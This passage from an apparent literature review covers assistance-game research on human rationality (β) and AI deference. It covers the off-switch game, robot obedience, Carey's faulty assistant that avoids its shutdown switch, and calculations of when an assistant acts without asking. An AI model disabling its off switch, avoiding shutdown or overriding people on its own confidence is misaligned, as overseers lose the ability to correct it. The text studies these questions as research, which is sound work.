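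Milli and Dragan also used data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people online. Participants crossed a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants played only for points, while others knew that a learner would see their route and they would earn a bonus for the learner's score. Each assistant had to infer from the route which colours were safe.

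As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal assistant did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal assistant did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, although this difference wasn't significant. The pragmatic assistant did better in simulations with humans who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem must be that real teachers don't follow it.

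One possible reason is that some of the would-be teachers weren't teaching much. The pedagogic model fitted only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of people, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's barely changed. The pragmatic assistant still scored higher than the literal one in that simulation, so people must also depart from the model in other ways that the researchers didn't identify.

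A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people's actions far better than a model of either alone, but an assistant that used it inferred the rewards no more accurately. Milli and Dragan prove that better prediction can even make inference worse. In their small numerical example, the worse predictor infers the goal more accurately because its error happens to cancel out a wrong prior, which treats two goals as equally likely when one is twice as common in the data. The example does not establish how often this happens in practice.

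Lazarski and Fisac respond that pragmatic assistants have an advantage whether or not the human model is accurate, because they are more responsive to what the person does. In the block game, a person with a pragmatic assistant can get either shape by choosing the right first move, while a person with a literal assistant may be unable to get the wide one. They call the pragmatic assistant corrigible for this reason, but corrigibility in this sense doesn't cover whether the assistant would let the person switch it off.

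The reply doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem compares success rates for fixed ways of behaving, while the reply is about what a person could achieve if they learned how the assistant interprets them. That seems a reasonable standard for an assistant someone uses every day, but a poor one for an assistant that meets a stranger once and has to get the job right. Milli and Dragan suggest benefiting from teaching in a different way, by keeping the assistant simple and literal so that people can learn to teach it. This wouldn't help in the block game with b = 0.2, because no first move leads a literal assistant to build the wide shape.

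## When should the assistant defer to a human who makes mistakes?

An assistant that has inferred a person's goal and planned its help must still decide whether to go ahead or check with the person first. If the person always judged correctly, checking could only help. But a person who makes mistakes may veto a good plan or approve a bad one, so the right choice depends on β.

### The off-switch game

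Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the problem to one decision. The assistant has a plan worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant can do one of three things:

- Act at once, which yields U.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Propose the plan and wait. The human then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the assistant off, which yields 0.

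Acting at once covers any way of bypassing the human, so an assistant sabotaging its off switch and an assistant sending an email without asking count as the same choice in the model.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows a plan worth U. The assistant's incentive to defer is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

A perfectly rational human allows the plan only if U is positive. Let G be the expected gain from good plans (the chance that the plan is good times its average value when it is), and let L be the expected loss from bad ones. Acting at once is worth G − L, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth G because the human blocks every bad plan. Δ is therefore L when acting is better than switching off and G when it is worse, so Δ is the smaller of G and L.

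Neither G nor L can be negative, so deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Even an assistant that is 99% sure its plan is good gains by deferring, since the human will stop the plan in the 1% of cases where it is bad.

This argument holds only if the assistant is uncertain about U and the human is competent. If the assistant already knows U, a rational human can't improve on its choice, and one who might err can only make it worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

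### Adding softmax mistakes

A softmax human allows the plan with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). (As before, the formulas here multiply by β where the paper divides.) If the assistant's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

C is the event that the human overrules what the assistant would have done alone, and π′ is the slope of π, which equals β × π × (1 − π) for a softmax human. The first term is the benefit of having a human who is more likely to allow better plans. The second term is what the assistant would lose if the human's interventions were unrelated to the plan's value, like a power cut caused by lightning.

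The table shows both terms for a plan with an expected value of 1.

| σ | β | First term | Second term | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.236 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.562 | 0.352 | 0.210 |

The assistant should act without asking in the first row. It should defer if the human is more reliable (second row) or if it is less sure of the plan's value (third row). When μ = 0, the second term disappears, so the assistant should defer at any β above zero.

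A designer might therefore make the assistant more uncertain than the evidence warrants so that it defers more. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this increased deference but made the assistant less useful. The assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian belief. Excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more plans to choose from, because a very uncertain assistant can't tell which one to propose.

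"The Off-Switch Game" leaves the effects of a wrong human model to future work. It also notes that the human's decision is the assistant's only source of information in the game. An assistant with another source might disable its off switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself.

### Comparing accuracy with confidence

A simpler case shows what a wrong β does. Suppose the plan is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and the human judges it correctly with probability q = 1/(1 + exp(−β)). The three options are worth:

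- Acting at once: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
- Switching off: 0
- Deferring: pq − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − 1

Deferring beats acting if q is greater than p, and beats switching off if q is greater than 1 − p. The assistant should therefore defer only if the human is more likely than the assistant's best guess to be right about the plan. This requires β to exceed the absolute value of log(p/(1 − p)). The threshold is 0 at p = 0.5, 1.4 at p = 0.8, 2.9 at p = 0.95 and 4.6 at p = 0.99.

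At p = 0.8, the options are worth:

| Human's true β | Deferring | Acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

If the assistant assumes β = 3 when the true value is 0.5, it defers and gets 0.42 instead of 0.60. If it assumes 0.5 when the true value is 3, it acts and gets 0.60 instead of 0.75. The losses are similar, but the second mistake is harder to discover because an assistant that never asks doesn't find out how well the person would have judged.

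The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the plan is worth +10 or −10, the threshold at p = 0.95 falls from 2.9 to 0.29, because a softmax human rarely gets important decisions wrong. An assistant with this model will readily defer on important matters. This is sensible only if the person judges important matters better.

### Other patterns of error

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both the normal belief and the softmax rule. They show that the assistant needs only five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the human's accuracy in each case. Deferring is worth:

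P(good) × P(allowed if good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(allowed if bad) × average loss

(The formula in their theorem has a misprint, but their proof gives this version.) Deferring is better than acting if the human prevents more loss by blocking bad plans than they give up in gains by blocking good ones.

Whether the assistant should defer can depend on whether the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as the softmax model assumes. Suppose a plan is worth +1 with probability 0.95 and −6 otherwise, so that acting at once is worth 0.65 on average. A softmax human with β = 1 vetoes the good plan 27% of the time but allows the bad one only 0.25% of the time, so deferring is worth 0.69 and the assistant should defer. If the human instead makes the wrong choice 27% of the time in both cases, perhaps because they can't see what would go wrong, deferring is worth only 0.61 and the assistant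 should act at once.

Wängberg and colleagues model an error-prone human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function. Benavoli and colleagues object that people who make mistakes aren't trying to minimise their own utility. This is a fair objection to the interpretation, but it doesn't affect the calculation, because with only two options, someone who picks the wrong one makes the same choice as a minimiser, whatever the reason.

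### Should robots be obedient?

In the off-switch game, the assistant has a fixed belief about the plan. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead studies an assistant that learns from the human's orders. At each step the human orders an action, and the assistant either follows the order or does something else. The paper measures *obedience*, the probability of following the order, and the *autonomy advantage*, the expected extra reward compared with always obeying.

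"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) proves that the best assistant follows every order only if the human is perfectly rational. With a softmax human, the assistant does better if it sometimes disobeys, because it can learn the human's goal from earlier orders and then recognise an order that doesn't serve that goal. Eventually, it obeys only the orders that are best for the human's goal.

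At each step of the simulations, the assistant chose among ten actions, each described by ten features. In a real task, these might include speed or comfort. The reward was a weighted sum of the features, and the assistant had to learn the weights. The human's β was 0.5 in the convention used here, which is written as 2 in the paper because it divides by β. Over time, the autonomy advantage rose and obedience fell. When the human was less rational, the assistant eventually gained more, but it took longer because each order gave it less information.

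Milli and colleagues also examined what happens when the assistant assumes the wrong β. This can change what the best assistant does, because β determines how much the orders count relative to the prior. But it makes no difference to an assistant that ignores the prior and uses the reward weights that make the orders most probable. Because β only rescales the rewards, halving the assumed value doubles the estimated weights and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. The proof assumes that people's errors follow the softmax rule at some β.

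An assistant whose model left out features the person cares about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the assistant more obedient, but it still gained from its autonomy. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features.

In the extreme case, an order makes no sense under any goal the assistant can represent. For example, if three actions score −1, 0 and +1 on every feature, no choice of weights makes the middle action strictly the best. If that action is "do nothing", an assistant that relies on its estimated weights has no reason to obey an order to take it.

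This suggests a way to detect missing features. An assistant that uses the most probable weights and has seen only one order should almost always agree with it, because some set of weights nearly always makes that order the best choice. To test its model, the assistant obeys the first ten orders regardless and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise.

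### When the reward function is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers errors that this test can miss. In one game, the assistant chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely goals the human has. Only the human knows the goal. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer wrote a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so that the assistant values the risky plan at 2 or 54.

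A faulty assistant prefers the risky plan under either goal, so nothing the human says about the goal can change its choice. It does serious harm in 5% of games, and the average loss of 2.5 outweighs anything the pair can gain in the other games. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the assistant has no reason to obey it.

In the two-value case, this is like an assistant with p = 1, which would defer only to a human who never errs. A better estimate of β wouldn't help, since Carey's assistant already assumes that the human picks the best action more than 99% of the time. (The errors in this model are random choices, not softmax ones.)

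Carey then programs the assistant to shut down whenever the human tells it to. This raises the best average result to 0.9 if the assistant can't avoid the situation in which the switch works. The faulty version avoids that situation when it can. Offering a large reward for shutting down makes even a working assistant shut down. Compensating the assistant for exactly what it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly worse off, but not if it leaves it slightly better off.

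The test that Milli and colleagues propose also fails if the assistant can't tell two actions apart. If it records a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one, it will seem to predict the human perfectly during the trial period and do the wrong thing afterwards. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately, not on the whole reward model being right.

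*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether conditional obedience is a feature or a bug. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that any method can fail if programmers implement it wrongly, but Carey argues that an off switch exists for exactly those failures.

The same post examines three assumptions that can fail even in a correct program: the game lasts one round, the human is rational, and oversight doesn't reduce the payoff. In a longer game, an assistant that shuts down also gives up later chances to learn and help. If asking reduces the payoff by c in the two-value case, an assistant that favours acting should ask only if q is greater than p + c. With c = 0.05, an assistant that is 96% sure of its plan shouldn't consult even a perfect human.

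### Learning the person's preferences first

Benavoli and colleagues, whose model of Gaussian noise appeared earlier, also have the assistant learn what the person wants. The person first sends the assistant a set of comparisons, such as which of two risottos with different amounts of butter they prefer. The assistant uses these to infer a probability distribution over the person's whole utility function, then decides whether to try a new recipe, ask first or keep the old one.

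The main results match those of the original game. Deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives. When the human's choices are noisy, deferring is never best for an assistant that is certain of the human's preferences, but it may be best for one that is uncertain.

Benavoli and colleagues also consider a person who makes no random errors but can't tell two options apart when their values are too close. This person never makes a large mistake. An assistant that knows the person's preferences exactly loses by deferring only when the options are close in value. Otherwise, deferring is as good as acting. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is necessary for deference here too, which seems too strong when the options are far apart in value.

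In 1,000 simulations, the assistant received 30 noisy comparisons and computed its belief in one of four ways. The version that kept only its best estimate never deferred, as the theory requires. The other three made similar decisions, which suggests that even a rough measure of uncertainty is enough. Benavoli and colleagues recommend against building assistants on models that give only a single prediction, such as standard neural networks.

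This complicates the earlier result about a wrong β, because the assistant that Milli and colleagues found to be robust also acts on a single estimate. In their game this does no harm, because the human gives an order at every step and the assistant never has to decide whether to ask. In the off-switch game, an assistant that treats its estimate as certain would not defer to a softmax human at any finite β, so it is insensitive to errors in β only because it never consults the human.

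*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) identifies another way to misjudge people. Someone forced to choose between two options they consider incomparable may choose differently on different occasions. The assistant will mistake this for error. It may then underestimate how well the person judges options they can compare, and defer too little. The comparisons used to train language models often force such choices.

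### A rational human who lacks information

People can also make bad decisions because they don't know what the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that the assistant may then have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In their example, an assistant has some code that would delete files for a person. Only the person knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the old or new type. All four combinations are equally likely.

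| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. Under the best plan, the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, for an average of 1.75.

Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less. The assistant can always trust a rational human with the decision only when the human knows everything the assistant knows. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies a similar problem in which the human knows the goal but only the assistant knows how good its proposals are.

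For the softmax model, this means that a person's β can't be the only measure of how far to trust their judgement.

### Giving deference priority

An assistant can also be designed to defer without comparing the human's accuracy with its own confidence. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the assistant five separate objectives, weighted so that lower ones can't outweigh higher ones. Deferring to the human comes first, followed by keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and, last, doing the task. In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues also give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task.

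Such an assistant would defer in the two-value case even at p = 0.8 and β = 0.5, accepting an expected value of 0.42 instead of 0.60. Errors in the learned objectives can still undermine the guarantee, but Nayebi proves that the bound on violations grows only in proportion to the error and shrinks as the designer widens the gaps between the weights. The outcome still depends on the human's judgement, because the proof that the human benefits assumes an overseer who switches the assistant off whenever the task's expected value is negative.

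## How is the rationality parameter chosen or learned?

The rules for when to defer and when to help take β as given. In practice, a designer has to choose β or the assistant has to estimate it from behaviour. Either way, someone must first fix the scale of the rewards.

### Why β depends on the reward scale

In the softmax rule, β always appears multiplied by a Q-value, so multiplying every reward by 10 and dividing β by 10 changes no prediction. A person crossing a grid who loses 1 for each step and has β = 2 behaves the same as one who loses 10 for each step and has β = 0.2, so the assistant cannot tell from behavior which description is right.

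The two-goal example avoids the problem because the difference in value is always 1. When a robot is still learning the reward function, that difference isn't fixed. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, consider a robot arm whose goal θ is a list of weights, one for each feature of the task, such as the distance between a cup and the table. Multiplying θ by a positive number c and dividing β by c leaves the probabilities unchanged. The paper therefore allows only lists of weights whose squares add up to 1, which makes β comparable across the robot's possible goals.

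Even after the reward weights are rescaled, β depends on the units of the features. If one distance is measured in centimetres instead of metres, the same preferences need a weight a hundredth of the size for that feature, so rescaling the weights gives a different β. A value of β from one paper may therefore be meaningless in another.

The restriction also treats every goal as equally important to the person. Someone who cares only slightly where the cup goes can make the same choices as someone who cares a great deal but is clumsy, and the robot will give both the same low β.

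### Using a default

The simplest method needs no data, since the designer just picks a number. Leaving β out of the formula, as developers of reward models usually do, amounts to picking 1. Ghosal and colleagues found that other earlier work fixed β, often by rule of thumb, and used the same value for every kind of feedback. This is still common. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods require the designer to specify β, and leaves learning it to future work. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives the standard formula for training reward models with no rationality parameter at all. (It uses the letter β for something else, a setting that controls how far a language model may drift from its earlier version during training.)

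A learned reward model can scale its scores to compensate for a default value of β, but if the programmer has already fixed the rewards, the default determines how error-prone the person is assumed to be. With β = 1 and a penalty of 1 per step, the best action is 2.7 times as likely as one that wastes a step. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, it is only 1.1 times as likely. A programmer who chooses the penalty for convenience therefore also sets, perhaps without noticing, how competent the person is in the assistant's model.

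### Calibrating on a known goal

Ghosal and colleagues measure β instead. They give the person a known goal, record what the person chooses and find the β that makes those choices most probable. For a single choice c, the estimate is:

β̂ = the β that maximises [β r(c) − log Σ exp(β r(c′))]

Here r(c) is the expected reward of the chosen option under the known goal, and the sum runs over all the options. If the person makes several choices, the assistant adds up the bracketed terms for those choices before maximising. At the best β, the softmax model's expected reward equals the expected reward of the options the person chose.

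In the two-goal example, the estimate of β is the logarithm of the number of right moves divided by the number of wrong ones. Someone who makes 15 right moves out of 20 gets an estimate of 1.1, and someone who makes 19 gets 2.9. With 20 out of 20 the estimate is infinite, which restores the assumption of perfect choice that softmax was supposed to replace. A person whose true β is 3 has a 38% chance of making no mistakes in 20 moves. The estimate is more precise for less reliable people, but at β = 1 its standard error after 20 moves is still about 0.5.

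Ghosal and colleagues used four known reward functions in their simulations, with five pieces of feedback on each. In a study with seven people, they collected five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, then used the data from four of the functions to estimate β for the fifth. Each demonstration gives more information about β than a comparison does because it contains many separate choices.

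Because the rewards are known, calibration also determines the scale, if the later task uses the same units. But it is hard to get a person to adopt a goal that isn't theirs. If they misunderstand it or don't care about it, this will show up as noise in the estimate. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge the problem but cite an earlier driving-simulator study in which this type of calibration worked well. The estimate may also not apply to other goals. In their simulations, the fitted β varied little from goal to goal for short-sighted people but much more for people who were too optimistic about their luck.

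### Starting from a prior

A prior over β prevents infinite estimates. Guo and Gmytrasiewicz (2011), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality of Agents During Interactions*, found one that is easy to update when the values U(a) of the actions are known and the person faces the same decision repeatedly:

f(β) ∝ exp(βu) / (Σ exp(β U(a)))ⁿ

After each action, the assistant adds that action's value to u and adds 1 to n. These two numbers hold everything it has learned about β. Guo and Gmytrasiewicz suggest starting with n = 0 and u slightly below zero. Starting with u = −0.1 gives β an exponential prior with a mean of 10.

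They try this on a person choosing between actions worth 0, 2 and 10:

| Actions observed | Mean β | Chance that the next action is the best one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 98.8% |
| The best action, 3 times | 10.2 | 99.6% |
| The best action, 30 times | 10.5 | 99.96% |
| Each action once | 0.11 | 55% |
| Each action 10 times | 0.03 | 40% |

Guo and Gmytrasiewicz call the starting prior uninformed because it is almost flat in β, but it strongly favours competent behaviour. It puts 90% of its weight on values of β above 1, and with these rewards a person with any such β picks the best action more than 99.9% of the time. So 30 perfect choices hardly change the mean, while three choices that look random reduce it almost a hundredfold.

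The method also works when the person faces a limited number of different decisions, if the assistant keeps a separate count for each. If the values can vary continuously, the assistant cannot compress its observations into a fixed set of numbers. It must round the values or compute the update numerically, usually on a grid of possible βs.

### Inferring the goal and β together

An assistant that doesn't know the goal can hold a joint belief over both unknowns and update it by Bayes' rule:

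new P(θ, β) = (1/Z) × old P(θ, β) × π_H(a | s, θ, β)

An assistant can infer β together with the human's goal. It then computes the probability of each goal by adding up the joint probabilities of that goal and each value of β. This needs no separate calibration, but with G goals and K values of β, the assistant must track G × K combinations.

Suppose that in the two-goal example β is equally likely to be 0.2 or 3, and both goals are equally likely. The table compares an assistant that infers β and the goal jointly with one that assumes β = 3.

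| Moves towards A and B | Probability that β = 3 | Belief in A, joint inference | Belief in A, β fixed at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 3 and 2 | 3% | 56% | 95% |
| 6 and 5 | 0.02% | 55% | 95% |
| 5 and 0 | 92% | 98% | above 99.99% |

The first move provides no evidence about β, because when the goal is unknown, a reliable person and an erratic one are each equally likely to start in either direction. The evidence comes from whether the moves agree with each other. With β fixed, the belief depends only on A's lead, so it is the same in the first three rows. Under joint inference, a person who keeps changing direction is probably unreliable, so the lead gets less weight.

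The prior and the spacing of the grid still matter. Bobu and colleagues start with equal probability on every combination of goal and β in their grid. The grid in CLIPS, the assistant that combines actions with instructions, runs from 0.125 to 32. If every number in that range were equally likely, the assistant would predict a wrong move in the two-goal example only 2% of the time. If every doubling of β were equally likely, so that the range from 0.5 to 1 had the same weight as 16 to 32, it would predict one 18% of the time. The second prior seems more sensible for someone the assistant has not observed before, because increasing β above about 5 barely changes what the person does.

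### β as confidence in the model

β can also change during a task. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, study a small drone that has to cross a room without hitting someone who is walking there. The drone isn't helping the person, but it uses the same softmax model to predict where they will go. The model assumes that the person is heading for a known place by the shortest route. If they turn aside to avoid a coffee spill that the drone doesn't know about, they will look irrational.

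Fisac and colleagues treat β as a drone's confidence in its model of how a person walks. After each step the person takes, the drone updates a probability distribution over about ten values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. High values gain weight when the person walks as predicted, which narrows the predicted path. Otherwise, low values gain weight, the prediction spreads out, and the drone keeps further away. The drone accepts only plans whose estimated probability of a collision is at most 1%.

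Between updates, the drone also moves its belief slightly back towards an even spread, so that older observations count for less. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) has a similar step that mixes in a little of the original prior b₀ each time:

belief before the next observation = (1 − ε) × current belief + ε × b₀

Without this, a long run of predictable behaviour would make the assistant slow to notice a change. In the two-goal example, suppose the assistant knows that the person wants A and starts with β equally likely to be 0.2 or 3. After 20 right moves, the odds are about 59,000 to 1 in favour of β = 3. It then takes five wrong moves in a row to make β = 0.2 more likely, compared with two when ε = 0.05.

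To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings. They then simulated a drone flying through each recording, with β either inferred or fixed at 0.05 or 10. With distances in metres, someone with β = 10 is 22,000 times less likely to take an action that adds a metre to their route than the best action, while someone with β = 0.05 is almost as likely to take either.

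| Setting | Distance kept from the person | Time the drone took |
|---|---|---|
| The model is complete | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| The person avoids an unknown spill | Greatest when β was inferred | Shortest when β was inferred |
| The person walks to an unknown destination | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter when β was inferred |

Inferring β did no harm when the model was right and helped when it was wrong. But both fixed values were extreme, so the experiment doesn't show how much better inferring β is than using a well-chosen constant. The people in the recordings also couldn't react to the drone, whereas someone in the same room might step aside or stop to look at it.

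Later work on safe navigation uses the same idea. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) applies it to predicting other vehicles, starting with equal probability on each level of β. The scale of β is reversed in this paper, so an infinite β means ignoring the prediction model. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) speeds up the inference with hardware acceleration.

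### When a correction makes no sense

When an assistant learns from people, a poor model can lead it to infer the wrong goal as well as make wrong predictions. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm away from their body. The robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people. If the push also brings the arm closer to the table, the robot will conclude that the person wanted it there and keep the arm low from then on.

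Their method checks whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change the robot noticed. If u is the push and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, the estimate is:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here ‖u‖ is the size of the push and k is the number of separate forces that make it up, one for each joint. If the arm has seven joints and the smallest sufficient push has size 1, a push of size 1.1 gives β̂ = 17 and a push of size 2 gives β̂ = 1.2. A person who wanted the arm nearer the table would have pushed straight down, so a mostly sideways push gets a low β̂ and the robot learns little from it. This β is in units of effort, so its values aren't comparable with those in the two-goal example.

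To decide what counts as a low β̂, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a moving robot arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of a cup it was carrying. They then calculated β̂ as if the robot knew about some of these features and not others. It was significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature that the person meant to correct. From these data they estimated how likely each value of β̂ is when the robot knows about the feature being corrected and when it doesn't. The robot uses these estimates to decide how much to change its goal.

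In a second study, 12 people corrected a robot that used either this method or a standard one that learns fully from every push. When the robot lacked the feature people were trying to correct, the new method had significantly lower regret, a measure of how far the robot's behaviour was from what they wanted. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. Although the new method keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, the robot still doesn't learn to keep away from people.

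### Does a low β describe the person?

The 2020 paper by Bobu and colleagues applies joint inference of the goal and β to whole demonstrations. In its examples, the robot has features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. It infers the right goal and the highest available β from a flawless computer-generated demonstration of keeping a cup near the table. When a person demonstrates the same thing slightly clumsily, it infers the right goal with a lower β and less certainty. A third demonstration, also flawless and computer-generated, keeps the cup away from a person's body, which the robot has no feature for. The robot then spreads its belief almost evenly over all the goals and puts most of its weight on the lowest values of β.

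A perfect demonstrator therefore received the worst score. β measures how well the person's behaviour fits the assistant's model, so β can be low because the person is erratic or because the model leaves something out. Similarly, in the experiments on how people interpret moving figures, allowing for changes of goal raised the best-fitting β.

A drone should keep its distance from someone it can't predict, whatever the reason. But the reason can matter when a robot responds to a correction. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with a low β for every goal could ask the person to explain, or ignore the correction and continue as before. Ignoring it is reasonable if the person knocked the robot by accident, but bad if they were trying to protect themselves.

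The distinction matters most when the assistant decides whether to defer. In the off-switch game, a lower β gives the assistant less reason to let the person overrule it. The assistant should defer less if β is low because the person makes mistakes. But if β is low because the assistant has left out something the person cares about, it will start overriding people when it understands them least. Under the obedience test described earlier, the assistant does the opposite with the same kind of evidence and keeps obeying when its model fits badly. An assistant that infers β as a measure of confidence shouldn't also use it to judge the person's competence.

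Bobu and colleagues accept that their method can also make the opposite error, mistaking a missing feature for slight noise when a goal the robot knows about happens to explain the input fairly well. This becomes more likely as the robot's list of possible goals grows, and they think only a lot more input from the person can resolve it. With enough input, no single goal will fit all the person's actions, even if each action fits some goal.

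### Letting β vary by situation

Using a single β assumes that a person is equally reliable in every state. Hanina, Mirsky and colleagues (2022) instead give each state its own value in *Quantifying Human Rationality in Ad-hoc Teamwork*. They used data from 45 people who each played 16 versions of a game in which a worker walks to a workstation and a computer-controlled partner fetches the right tool. Because the goals were known, they could calculate the share of moves in each state that lay on a shortest path.

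Of the 399 states that anyone visited, about 60% had a share close to 1, and about 30% had a share between 0.5 and 0.9. In roughly 10% the share was close to zero, but most of these were states that only one person had visited. The method converts each share R into a rationality value proportional to:

1/|log(R + ε)| − 1/|log ε|

with ε = 0.00001. A state with one visit therefore gets a value of 0 if the move was wrong and about 100,000 if it was right. The formula also gives a positive value to someone who picks the best of four moves by chance a quarter of the time, whereas softmax would give them β = 0. The results are good evidence that the rate of mistakes varies from place to place, but the individual values aren't reliable enough for an assistant to use. Hanina and colleagues expect more data to smooth them out, and suggest borrowing information from neighbouring states.

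*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes β a function of the state's features, so data from one state can help estimate β in others. The probability of a path then depends on the sum of β(s) × r(s) over its states. With one person and an unknown goal, the scale problem arises separately in every state, because a reward of 2 with β = 1 has the same effect as a reward of 1 with β = 2.

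Lerner's solution is to observe several people who share a goal but differ in skill. This helps, but if everyone is clumsy in the same state, the data may look the same as if little were at stake there. The form chosen for β(s) has to rule out this ambiguity. Lerner reports recovering the right parameters in a small simulation but didn't run most of the planned experiments, including those on recordings of 88 people playing a cooking game.

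β can also vary by feature. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a person first demonstrates a task freely, then gives further demonstrations after the robot asks them to attend to particular features. The model gives each set of demonstrations its own list of β values, one for each feature, but a single shared goal. If someone ignores the distance to a laptop at first and keeps well away from it when asked to pay attention, the robot can infer that they cared about it all along. The first set alone would fit a person who didn't care equally well.

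### Letting β vary by rater

Language-model developers collect comparisons from many raters, and the standard method pools them as if they came from one person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reviews a common extension that gives each rater a separate β in the Bradley–Terry formula.

If two raters repeatedly judge the same pair of answers, and one prefers answer A 73% of the time and the other 95%, the second rater's β must be about three times the first's. The data determine only this ratio, because the scale of the rewards is arbitrary. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) fixes the scale by setting β to 1 for an ideal rater and 0 for one who answers at random.

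The same paper also considers a rater who sometimes doesn't try and picks an answer at random. This rater's chance of a mistake doesn't shrink to zero as the difference between the answers grows. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a related model in which raters report the opposite of their judgement with a fixed probability. If that probability is 5%, they still choose the worse answer about 5% of the time when the other is better by 10, compared with only 0.7% for a rater with β = 0.5. A developer who fits a β to a rater who sometimes picks at random will underestimate how often the rater gets easy questions wrong or how well they judge difficult ones.

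*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* also discusses models in which β can be negative, for a rater who reliably prefers the worse answer. Once the model has identified such a rater, it can reverse their choices and learn from them. But reversing the sign of every rater's β and of every reward leaves the model's predictions unchanged. This is the scale problem again, with a multiplier of −1. To tell good answers from bad ones, the developer needs a further assumption, such as that most raters are honest.

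Many raters label only a few pairs, so their individual estimates are as unstable as the short calibrations above. *PEBS* (2026) addresses this with empirical-Bayes shrinkage, which estimates how much raters differ overall and pulls each rater's calibration towards the group, more strongly for raters with less data.

Using one β per rater still assumes that a rater who is good at judging computer code is equally good at judging poetry. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covers recent extensions that let β depend on the type of question or on characteristics of the rater. All of these models can treat disagreement as unreliability if they assume that the raters share one reward function. A rater who consistently prefers short answers when most others prefer long ones will get a low or negative β, even if they never make a mistake.

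## What does the assistant do wrong when it assumes the wrong rationality?

An assistant that overestimates β acts too early, and one that underestimates it usually waits too long. In the two-goal example, suppose the person's true β is 1 and the assistant helps as soon as it is more than 90% sure of the goal. This threshold makes sense if helping with the right goal earns 1 and helping with the wrong one loses 9, because the expected gain and loss are then equal at 90%.

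| Assumed β | Lead it waits for | Average moves watched | Its belief when it helps | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 48 | 90% | above 99.99% |
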